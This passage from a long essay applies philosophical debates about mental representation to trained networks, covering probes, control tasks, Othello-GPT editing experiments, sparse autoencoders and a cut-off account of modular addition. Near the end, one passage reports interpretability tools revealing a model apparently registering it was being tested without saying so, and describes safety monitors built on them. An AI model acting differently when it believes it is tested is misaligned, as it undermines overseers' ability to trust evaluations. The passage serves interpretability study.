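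Shea's answer begins by contrasting such a network with a gun's firing pin. In the gun, each step outside the mechanism matches one step inside it, so saying that the pin represents a finger on the trigger only relabels the mechanism. In the sorting network, objects 3 and 4 differ in both size and brightness, yet both activate the output node for box B. At the level of the sensors, we can only list the two cases as small and bright or large and dark, but both objects are solid. Shea calls this *bridging*, and argues that an explanation confined to sensors, inner states and movements misses such patterns.

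He is right that we have to mention what the objects have in common but, as with the coin sorter, a sceptic can do that without ascribing any content. Shea considers this move too. Explaining each case separately, by its correlations, robustness and history, makes the explanation more complicated. It also misses that these things tend to occur together, since learning favours robust behaviour and tracking the environment is a good way to achieve it. A sceptic who instead treats the combination as a unit, and generalises about it, accepts everything in Shea's theory except the word "representation".

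This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the combination explains nothing, but it is an incomplete reply to Ramsey. Ramsey asked in 2007 whether a state does the *job* of a representation, and the usefulness of grouping certain properties together doesn't settle that. The reply also shifts the benefit of the grouping to comparisons between many systems. If we know a single sorter's training in full, we already have the separate facts, and putting them under one word tells us little new. Similarly, calling a fox a predator adds nothing to a full list of what the fox does, but biologists need the word to generalise about foxes, hawks and sharks.

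Shea accepts that content may add little to some explanations. A thermostat that has separate sensors for sunlight and heat and controls both a radiator and an air vent may meet his conditions, but a representational explanation of it would be hardly any better than a causal one. He also leaves open whether contents are causes. A peg's square shape explains why it won't go into a round hole, even if only the material of the wood exerts force, and contents may explain success in a similar way.

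### Egan's gloss

Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, agrees with Shea that the vehicles are real, but thinks we can give a theory of how a system works without saying what in the world they are about. Her example is an adding machine. A device adds if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that the states for $n$ and $m$ always cause the state for $n + m$. This takes two mappings. One groups the physical states into vehicles, leaving out differences that don't matter to the process. The other assigns numbers to the vehicles, which Egan calls their *mathematical content*. A complete computational theory also includes the algorithm and what she calls an ecological component, which covers facts about the system's normal surroundings, such as which inner states reliably correlate with which things outside.

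For the sorting network, such a theory would specify a function from two numbers to a choice of box, and the nodes and weights that compute it. It would also state that hidden node 3 is normally active when object 3 is present. Egan holds that such a theory is enough to explain both the network's success and its occasional failure. She treats the claim that node 3 represents object 3 as part of an *intentional gloss*, an informal commentary on the theory.

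The gloss has several uses. It connects the arithmetic with our original question, how the network *recognises* solid objects. It helps us follow the processing, since "features, then object, then box" is easier to remember than a list of activations. It also lets us classify the network's runs as accurate or mistaken. Early in an investigation, it can fill a gap in the theory, as when a vision scientist supposes that something in the brain represents edges and then looks for it.

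Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* sums up her 2025 book in three claims. Calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. A state of the same kind could have had a different content, or none. People always ascribe content for some purpose. In the discussion below the summary, she returns to the frog and says we may choose the content "fly" to explain the frog's role in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

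Shea gets a single answer, flying food, because he has decided in advance that task performance is what needs explaining. Given that decision, there may well be an objective fact about which correlation explains performance best, as he maintains. But someone who studies the frog's eye and prefers "small dark moving thing" isn't making a mistake.

Egan may seem to have eliminated content under another name. As Shea notes, Ramsey's 1997 paper distinguished two ways representations might earn their keep. They might help people think about a system or help explain causally what it does. Egan defends only their value for thinking about a system. She agrees with Ramsey about causal explanation, writing that "content doesn't causally explain anything".

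Ramsey concluded that connectionists could stop talking about representations without loss. Egan disagrees. She says that a connectionist model does posit representations if patterns of hidden activity play a causal role in it and the theorist assigns them contents. By Ramsey's standards, one could object that such patterns are only relays, so Egan has explained representation away. She replies that the same is true of every successful reduction. When biochemists explained life by molecular processes, the special force people had associated with life dropped out of the explanation, and this shouldn't be held against biochemistry.

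The comparison is fair, but it doesn't answer Ramsey's question about networks. Any relay that matters to a network's performance could become a representation once a theorist interprets it. Egan accepts this because she isn't offering a general theory of what representations are. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* uses this point to argue that views like hers remove the main reason for positing mental representations.

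### Can content stay outside the theory?

Bechtel objects that content guides research in neuroscience. Describing cells in the hippocampus as representing places led researchers to other cells involved in navigation, such as grid cells and head-direction cells. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, similarly argue that neuroscientists can't identify the vehicles without first assigning contents to them. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that researchers do have to look for a relation between neural activity and some feature of a stimulus or of behaviour, but that this relation is part of her theory, and whether it settles the content by itself is a further question. This is a good answer, but it also shows that she keeps much of what her critics call content and treats it as a correlation.

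Michael Rescorla's objection concerns Bayesian models of perception, which describe perceptual states as estimates of things such as shapes. If we delete the contents, nothing seems to be left to describe. Egan replies that these models don't yet specify any vehicles, so they aren't committed to representations in her sense. A trained network doesn't raise this problem, because we can always describe its states by their activations.

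Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, points out that our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. Orlandi also asks why Egan's mappings successfully predict what a system does. A realist can answer that the system's states really have contents. But Egan can answer, at least for the sorting network, that its causal organisation fits the function and its nodes correlate with the objects, so this question doesn't favour the realist.

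A reader of Egan's summary raised what is probably a harder problem. If our purposes decide which correlations matter, they shape the theory as well as the gloss. Egan replied that theorists describe their question in terms of knowing or recognising, but that the answer needn't use those terms. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how to choose among the correlations without relying on our purposes. Shea's appeal to training offers a way, because the history of feedback is a fact about the network, not about the person explaining it.

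### Correlation without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject content for a different reason. They are enactivists, who explain cognition by an organism's interaction with its surroundings. Their main argument, as reported in *Representation and mental representation* (Egan and Rupert 2018), is that covariation isn't content. The number of rings in a tree varies with the tree's age, but nothing about the rings is true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that adding a biological function of responding to something doesn't help. They call this the hard problem of content. They prefer to give up content rather than hope for some other natural explanation of it or accept it as a basic feature that nothing explains. They could therefore accept every fact that Shea cites about the sorting network and still deny that these facts add up to content.

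Rupert replies that scientists are free to define a theoretical relation and then find out whether it helps to explain the data. It is no objection that the relation doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by "content". On Rupert's view, a state that correlates with something becomes a *mental* representation under three conditions:

1. It belongs to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour.
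2. It helps to guide that behaviour partly because it makes a difference to how the system deals with the very thing it correlates with.
3. Its having this role depends on distinctively cognitive processing. One of Rupert's examples is back-propagation.

These conditions favour trained networks. The hidden units of the two-switch network could meet the last condition if we trained it by back-propagation, but apparently not if we set the same weights by hand, even though the two networks would work identically. Rupert also admits that a word can be redefined only so far. Ramsey could press him on this, since a useful relation might still not be representation.

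Rupert disagrees with Shea about which behaviour needs explaining. Rupert proposes behaviour that differs from the null hypothesis, which is roughly what we would expect by chance. Shea answers that, at least in many central cases, task functions pick out the successes. The sorting network supports Shea, because its behaviour would differ from chance as much if it always chose the wrong box as if it always chose the right one.

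### States that direct behaviour

*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) examines states that direct what a system does, whereas Ward observes that philosophers have mostly discussed states about how the world is. Ward holds that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can bring the outcome about through different behaviours. A state in the brain's premotor cortex that leads to grasping qualifies if it can prompt different finger movements for a slippery object or an injured hand. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract doesn't qualify, because it can do so in only one way. Ward calls such a cell a trigger, the counterpart of a mere receptor. The state's effect must also be specific to the outcome, so activity in the cerebellum that keeps us balanced doesn't represent throwing a ball, even though it helps us to throw one.

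In the sorting network, the output node for box B meets this requirement if the arm can use different movements to get an object there, depending on where the object lies. If the node always sets off the same movement, it is a trigger. Shea's requirement is weaker, since he asks for a robust outcome but not a variety of means.

It is hard to say what counts as a *different* behaviour. If we treated 80 and 90 heartbeats a minute as two behaviours, a heartbeat would represent the circulation of nutrients. Ward suggests limiting how finely we divide behaviour either by the purposes of the explanation or by the distinctions that the rest of the system makes, but sees drawbacks in both. On the first option, a state represents only relative to some context of explanation, which brings Ward close to Egan's view.

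Rosa Cao also looks at what a system does with its states. According to Ward, Cao held in 2022 that a state is a representation only if it has a certain functional role, and that good ascriptions of content improve our explanations. Cao thinks Ramsey dismissed receptors too quickly, but grants that scientists sometimes use the word "representation" as "mere shorthand for causal intermediaries". On this approach, we have to know how the later weights use hidden node 3's activity, not just that the node correlates with object 3.

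### Deleting the contents

Suppose we remove every statement about what the nodes represent from our explanation of the sorting network and leave everything else unchanged.

| Position | What the explanation would lose |
|---|---|
| Ramsey in 1997 | Nothing |
| Hutto and Myin | Nothing, because there were no contents to remove |
| Egan | No causes, but the link to our question about recognising objects, and the division of runs into accurate ones and mistakes |
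| Cao | Something, if the network uses the nodes' activity in the right way and the nodes aren't mere intermediaries |
| Rupert | Part of the reason why the nodes help to guide the sorting, if sorting counts as intelligent behaviour |
| Ward | For the output nodes, how the network gets objects into the right box by whatever movement is needed, or nothing if each node sets off one fixed movement |
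| Shea | A pattern that connects training, inner workings and success, and that recurs in other systems |

The table would be quite different if we also removed the correlations between the nodes and the objects. Nobody could then explain why solid objects end up in box B, so Egan needs the correlations as much as Shea does. Imagine a second network that sorts the same objects by their weight and the sound they make when tapped, and shares no inputs or connection weights with the first. To explain the success of both networks in the same terms, we have to say that training gave each of them a state that responds to solid objects and sends them to box B. Shea would count this as an explanation by content. Egan would keep the whole sentence in her theory and add "represents" in the gloss, while Hutto and Myin could accept the sentence as it stands.

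## Decoding and changing states in trained networks

Shea, Egan and their critics all rely on facts about which inner states correspond to which external things. Anyone can find these facts by inspecting a network that sorts four objects. But in a language model with billions of weights, researchers have to train a second, much smaller model to find them, and then change the states it identifies to see whether anything depends on those states.

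### What a probe measures

The small model is a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations $x$ in one layer of a language model distinguish nouns from verbs. She runs labelled sentences through the model, records $x$ for each word, and trains the probe to predict the label from $x$ alone. The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per label, so $Wx$ is a list of scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only $W$, not the language model. A nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer between $x$ and the scores. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on.

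If the probe does well, this shows only that the activations correlate with the part of speech. The two-switch network illustrates why. A nonlinear probe trained on the network's two inputs can learn to report without error whether exactly one switch is on. The network hasn't computed anything at that stage, so the probe computes the answer itself. If we then add a spare hidden unit that fires when both switches are off, and give its connection to the output a weight of zero, a probe can read "both off" from this unit even though the output never depends on it.

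*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the first point in general form. Processing can lose information about a property $Z$ but can't add any, so the activations $h(s)$ hold at most as much as the sentence $s$ itself:

$$I(Z; h(s)) \le I(Z; s)$$

Under a mild assumption, the internal states of the language models of the time contain as much of the relevant information as the input sentence does. If the only question were whether the information is there, we could probe the sentence instead of the network.

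### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell how much of the work a probe does itself. Others had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang preferred to think of them as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. For part-of-speech tagging, a control task gives every distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

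$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the random one could probably learn anything, so the 97% is weak evidence about the activations. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones with similar accuracy.

The method relies on the false assumption that activations can't help with a random task. Activations that keep track of which word is present make it easier to memorise a tag for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite.

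Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcuts they worry about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

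*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is fair if "encodes" means the property is easy to read off. But the spare unit in the two-switch network would pass with a perfect score even though it does nothing.

### A network trained on Othello moves

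In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) both read a network's states and changed them. They chose the board game Othello because the right answers are easy to compute. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

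Their network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each item in a sequence and updates it layer by layer, drawing on the lists for earlier items. Othello-GPT has eight layers and 512 numbers per list. Its vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each tile that is empty at the start. It was trained on games written as sequences of these words, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. Nobody supplied the rules, or the information that there was a board or that C4 is next to C5.

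Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain the first version's low error rate, because the rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02% when they removed one of the four possible openings, and with it a quarter of all possible games, from the training data.

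They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Probes on the untrained network beat constant guessing because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. But a nonlinear probe does almost no better than a linear one there, so the 1.7% must be partly due to training.

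The probe's success could still reflect a correlation that the network ignores. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the activations might only record the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training and use them to work out the board from that list.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They picked a tile, say a white one at E6, and moved the activations step by step in the direction that made the probe more confident of a board $B'$ in which E6 was black:

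$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $L$ is the probe's error relative to $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. This is the training rule from the 1980s, except that it adjusts the activations and holds the weights fixed. The edit has to be repeated over several layers, because later layers also draw on unedited activity. In one example, the network had changed the disc back by the next layer.

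If the network used its record of the board, it should now predict moves that are legal on $B'$. Li and colleagues took its top $n$ predictions, where $n$ is the number of legal moves on $B'$, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors, scored against $B'$, from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, using boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

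### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6% of tiles correctly, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75%. A year earlier, Li and colleagues had probed for colour and concluded that the network's record of the board was essentially nonlinear.

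The reason is the same as in the staircase light example. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its colour depends on whether two conditions agree, and no single weighted sum of the two can compute that. The nonlinear probe could compute it because it had a hidden layer. The probe itself was converting "mine" into "black", a step that was missing from the network's activations.

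With the right labels, editing requires only vector addition. Adding one fixed vector to the activations at every layer changed a disc from "yours" to "mine", with an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" vector removed a disc from the network's record, with only 0.02 errors.

The nonlinear edits had done about as well (0.12). On any given turn, making a disc black and making it "mine" (or "yours") are the same edit, so we can't tell from a successful intervention whether the state represents the disc's colour or whose it is. One vector per tile works on every turn, which favours "mine". Some parts of the network also attend only to every second move, which would make sense if it were distinguishing the two players' discs. And the rules for legal moves depend on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's, whatever their colours. On Shea's account,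 that should settle the question in favour of "mine", since it then explains the network's success without a further step.

The network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read the complete board with the earliest layer at which the legal moves were all correct. From about move 30, the midpoint of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. When few empty tiles remain and most of them are legal moves, some shortcut is probably good enough. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the shortcut and the board.

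In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards, and found that the models had learned similar features, so the result isn't specific to one small network. The editing experiments are better evidence of whether the models *use* what they learned. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, which tested models on Othello, navigation and logic puzzles. Models that did well on the existing tests could still differ a good deal in how coherent their inner picture was.

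### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure. According to Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

1. *Information.* The pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use.* The system uses this information to perform its task.
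3. *Misrepresentation.* The pattern can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

One of her examples shows why all three matter. A language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if something in the model represents parts of speech, the classification depends on that representation, and the representation is wrong about this word.

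A successful probe establishes the first criterion, that a network's state carries information about something. This clearly would not satisfy Ramsey, because a doorbell's wire also carries information about visitors without representing them. Probes measure such information better, but they still rely on the receptor notion of representation.

For use, Harding asks what happens when the information is removed. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a state $h$, so she treats probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention $a$ counts as removing information only if it makes every plausible, successful probe $g$ less certain about the property, where $H$ measures uncertainty:

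$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big)$$

If erasing information from a system's states makes it do worse at its task, the system was using that information. Harding restricts the test to "plausible" probes and suggests preferring linear and small ones. Erasing the information without changing anything else is harder than choosing a probe. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", the choice between "waves" and "wave" depends on which nouns are singular and on how the sentence fits together. If erasing the information about which nouns are singular also damages the information about sentence structure, the model will fail for a reason the researcher didn't intend.

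A gun's firing pin also meets this criterion. We can tell from its position whether somebody has pulled the trigger, and if we make its position independent of the trigger, the gun stops firing on command. So even a perfect test of use shows only that a state is a relay whose correlation matters to how the system works. That distinguishes the state from the spare hidden unit, but it falls short of what Ramsey asked for.

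Misrepresentation is the criterion that should exclude the firing pin, but on Harding's account it doesn't. Harding counts a state as incorrect if it leads the later stages to treat the input as having a property it lacks. Researchers can test for this by changing a correct state into an incorrect one, which should make performance worse, and by correcting an incorrect one, which should make it better. If a jolt moves the firing pin when nobody is touching the trigger, the rest of the gun behaves as if somebody had pulled the trigger. By Harding's standard the pin has misrepresented the trigger, whereas Ramsey would say that the gun has malfunctioned.

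Two other works drop this criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so the possibility of error isn't a useful diagnostic sign. It also objects that Harding stipulates the system's task, which makes what a state represents depend on the researcher's choice.

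A researcher can therefore satisfy all three of Harding's criteria and still not have answered the job description challenge. This does not refute Harding, who says the criteria are building blocks for a theory, not necessary and sufficient conditions.

### What Othello-GPT has that a firing pin lacks

The Othello experiments go beyond the three criteria in one respect. Changing a tile in Othello-GPT has the effect that the rules of the game require, which depends on the other tiles, whereas moving a firing pin always has the same effect. Suppose that somebody edits the third of four tiles in a row from "mine" to "yours", and that no other line matters.

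| Row before the edit | Row after the edit | Is a move on the empty first tile legal? |
|---|---|---|
| empty, yours, mine, mine | empty, yours, yours, mine | before: yes; after: yes |
| empty, yours, mine, empty | empty, yours, yours, empty | before: yes; after: no |

The edit is the same in both rows, but it should remove a legal move only in the second. Across 1,000 cases from whole boards, the network's predictions followed such differences with about one error in every eight or ten cases. So the later layers process the states of many tiles together, as the rules process discs. This closely resembles the car park, where a controller uses the sensors' states in place of the bays, a job Ramsey accepts as representational. It also resembles the family diagram, where rearranging the arrows changes the answers accordingly.

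The impossible boards are the best reply to the objection that, since the network only ever receives moves, these states are about the moves so far and not about a board. No legal sequence of moves leads to such a board, so a state edited to match one can't summarise any legal game. Yet the network predicts the moves that would be legal if the discs did lie that way.

A sceptic could grant that 64 states match 64 tiles, and that the later layers exploit the match, but still refuse to say that the states represent the tiles. As with the tug-of-war network, the explanation rests entirely on the match. The match explains why the network can deal with openings that were not in its training data, since legality depends on the board and whose turn it is, and not on how the discs got there. By Ramsey's 2007 standard, however, this sceptic is being stubborn. Ramsey asked for exactly this kind of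 structure, one that a system uses in place of its target, and claimed to find it mainly in classical programs.

Othello is an easy case in another way. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that its rules are in effect a grammar, which makes some moves permissible and others not. The board has 64 tiles, each in one of three states, and the experimenters knew this list of states in advance, but nobody has such a list for a model trained on most of the internet.

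### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get the list from the network itself. They rest on the idea of superposition, that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. (Ramsey used a similar word for know-how spread over weights. Here it is about activations.)

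Two units could represent three features in this way. Each feature corresponds to an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. When only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the activations are twice the second arrow. Taking their dot product with each arrow gives −1, 2 and −1, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths, 0, 2 and 0. When two features are active at strength 1 each, their readings are only half as large as they should be, so the scheme works well only if few features are active at a time.

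A sparse autoencoder has to learn the arrows. It turns activations $x$ into a much longer list of features $z$, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them. In the version that *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) sets out, the standard steps are:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$, the squared distance between $x$ and the rebuilt $\hat{x}$. The method must also keep $z$ sparse, meaning mostly zeros. Some versions penalise active features, while this one keeps the $k$ largest values in $z$ and sets the rest to zero. People, or another language model, then label each feature from the texts that activate it.

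*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the early papers on the method, and its title reflects the optimism of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the mood changed in 2024 and 2025. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious, or to text unrelated to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

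Williams and colleagues discuss a related problem, feature splitting, in which the number and fineness of the features depend on the experimenter's settings. They argue that this troubles only someone who expects a single correct way to divide up a network. That seems right for a researcher who wants useful parts, but it is less reassuring for one who claims that the network represents particular things and not others.

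The most damaging result comes from Heap and colleagues, who reported in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that the usual automatic scores for how interpretable a feature is don't distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper's earlier title, as cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), was even blunter, stating that sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialised transformers.

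A transformer with random weights still turns the same word into the same numbers every time, so some of the structure in the text survives, just as some information about the moves survived in the untrained Othello network. An autoencoder can find that structure and a person can label it. But a random transformer isn't good at anything, so there is no success for the labels to explain. This is a clear case of what Ramsey complained about in 1997, because people can interpret the network's states but the interpretation doesn't explain anything the network does.

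In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotional content, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and they want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Li and colleagues had done some of this by also probing an untrained network.

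Late in 2026 the company Goodfire challenged the idea behind the autoencoders. Its researcher Nick Cammarata, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. In preliminary checks of a large open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function. If this result holds up, large networks are closer to the local representations of the 1980s than almost anyone thought. Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks some readers have oversold it, because the 90% isn't comparable with the 1.7% from earlier research.

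*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes different kinds of evidence from Goodfire. One finding is that automatic descriptions of a neuron predict when it will fire. Given Heap and colleagues' result, this test would be worth repeating on a random network. Another finding is that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations makes the model's predictions only 2.9% worse. This bears more directly on Ramsey's question because it is evidence about which activity the model uses.

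Evidence from decoding a network's states can differ from evidence from changing them. A team at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Circuits Updates* (2026), as a preliminary result, that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. It is therefore worth knowing a feature's connections as well as which texts activate it.

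### What researchers mean by "representation"

Part of the confusion arises because machine learning researchers use the word "representation" more loosely than cognitive scientists do. Harding notes that many explanations of model behaviour still depend on the stricter notion. Williams and colleagues suspect that researchers call activations "representations" because they assume the stricter notion applies.

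Baker and colleagues think that the most permissive notion of representation, which requires only information, suits some research perfectly well, and that stricter notions aren't more correct. But they note that information alone can't explain some mistakes. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image left to right will reach to the left for things on her right, even though her visual system carries as much information about where things are as it did before.

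They also distinguish useful information from information in a usable format. Signals from the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but it takes a lof of processing before anything can act on it. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often treat information as being in a usable format if it can be linearly decoded. Showing that the brain or network actually uses the information requires causal evidence as well.

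Othello-GPT fits this scheme. The list of moves contains all the information about the board, but in a form that is hard to use. In the middle layers, a single weighted sum shows whether any given tile is "mine" or "yours". The edits show that later layers depend on this information. The claim that the network "represents the board" could mean that the information is present, that it is easy to read out, or that later layers use it, and only the last does much to answer Ramsey.

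*The Concept of Representation in ML* examines what happens when different senses of "representation" are confused. It criticizes the Platonic representation hypothesis of 2024, which holds that models are converging on the structure of reality. The hypothesis is based on the observation that larger and better models arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways, even when some trained on text and others on images. The paper replies that similar arrangements don't determine what the states are about. Gröger and colleagues also showed in 2026 that bigger models offer more chances for accidental similarity. When they corrected for this, much of the convergence disappeared, though local, task-related similarities remained. The same lesson can be drawn from Townsend's much smaller face networks.

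In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against looking for a single vehicle or format of representation, since a network may have several. If so, both sides of the dispute over whether neurons or directions are the vehicles could be partly right.

### From activity to text

The newest method uses a language model to describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The method works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

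This training does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. But in all three models the team tested, the descriptions read like plausible interpretations and became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, they also showed cases in which the model apparently registered that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. The team checked its findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

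In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained how this has changed the Anthropic team's plans. The team's main goal used to be to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, while translating activity into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Some of the monitors that Anthropic runs are already based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write is becoming a poorer guide to their reasoning. A group at Google DeepMind had made a similar turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical aims a year earlier,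 as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

This certainly counts against the idea that talk of content is idle. If the complete mechanism is out of reach for now, a researcher who gives up descriptions such as "registers that this is a test" is left with a long list of numbers and will miss things that matter. But Ramsey and Egan could both reply that such descriptions help us think about a system without causally explaining what it does. A monitor doesn't need a causal explanation, because it only has to be right often enough. Similarly, a doctor can rely on a thermometer without supposing that the patient's body uses the height of the mercury for anything.

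If another network can rebuild an activation from a description, that also shows, strictly speaking, only that the description carries information about the activation. The description might include details that the later layers ignore, or contain "this is a test" where "this prompt is oddly formal" would fit the processing better. Further evidence could come from an intervention like those in the Othello experiments. Researchers would have to put the "test" state into an ordinary conversation, change as little else as possible, and check whether the model then behaves as it does when somebody is testing it.

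## Networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers know what some of Othello-GPT's states stand for, but not every step it takes to get from a list of moves to a legal next move. For a few smaller networks, they have worked out nearly the whole algorithm. These networks allow a cleaner test of Ramsey's question, because we can write down the algorithm first and then ask what a claim about representation would add.

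The best-known case is clock arithmetic, also called modular addition. You add two numbers and subtract a fixed number, the modulus, whenever the total reaches it. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with a modulus of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own input code, and the codes did not show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

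The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

### Addition as rotation

The trained network's first weights turn each number into a point on each of several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ lies at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the activations contain the point's coordinates, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. In the network the team studied most closely, the five frequencies that mattered were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, each number is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45°, past the one before.

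The middle of the network combines the coordinates of the two inputs in the way that school trigonometry prescribes for adding angles. With $\theta$ for the angle of $a$ on a given circle and $\varphi$ for the angle of $b$, it computes:

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

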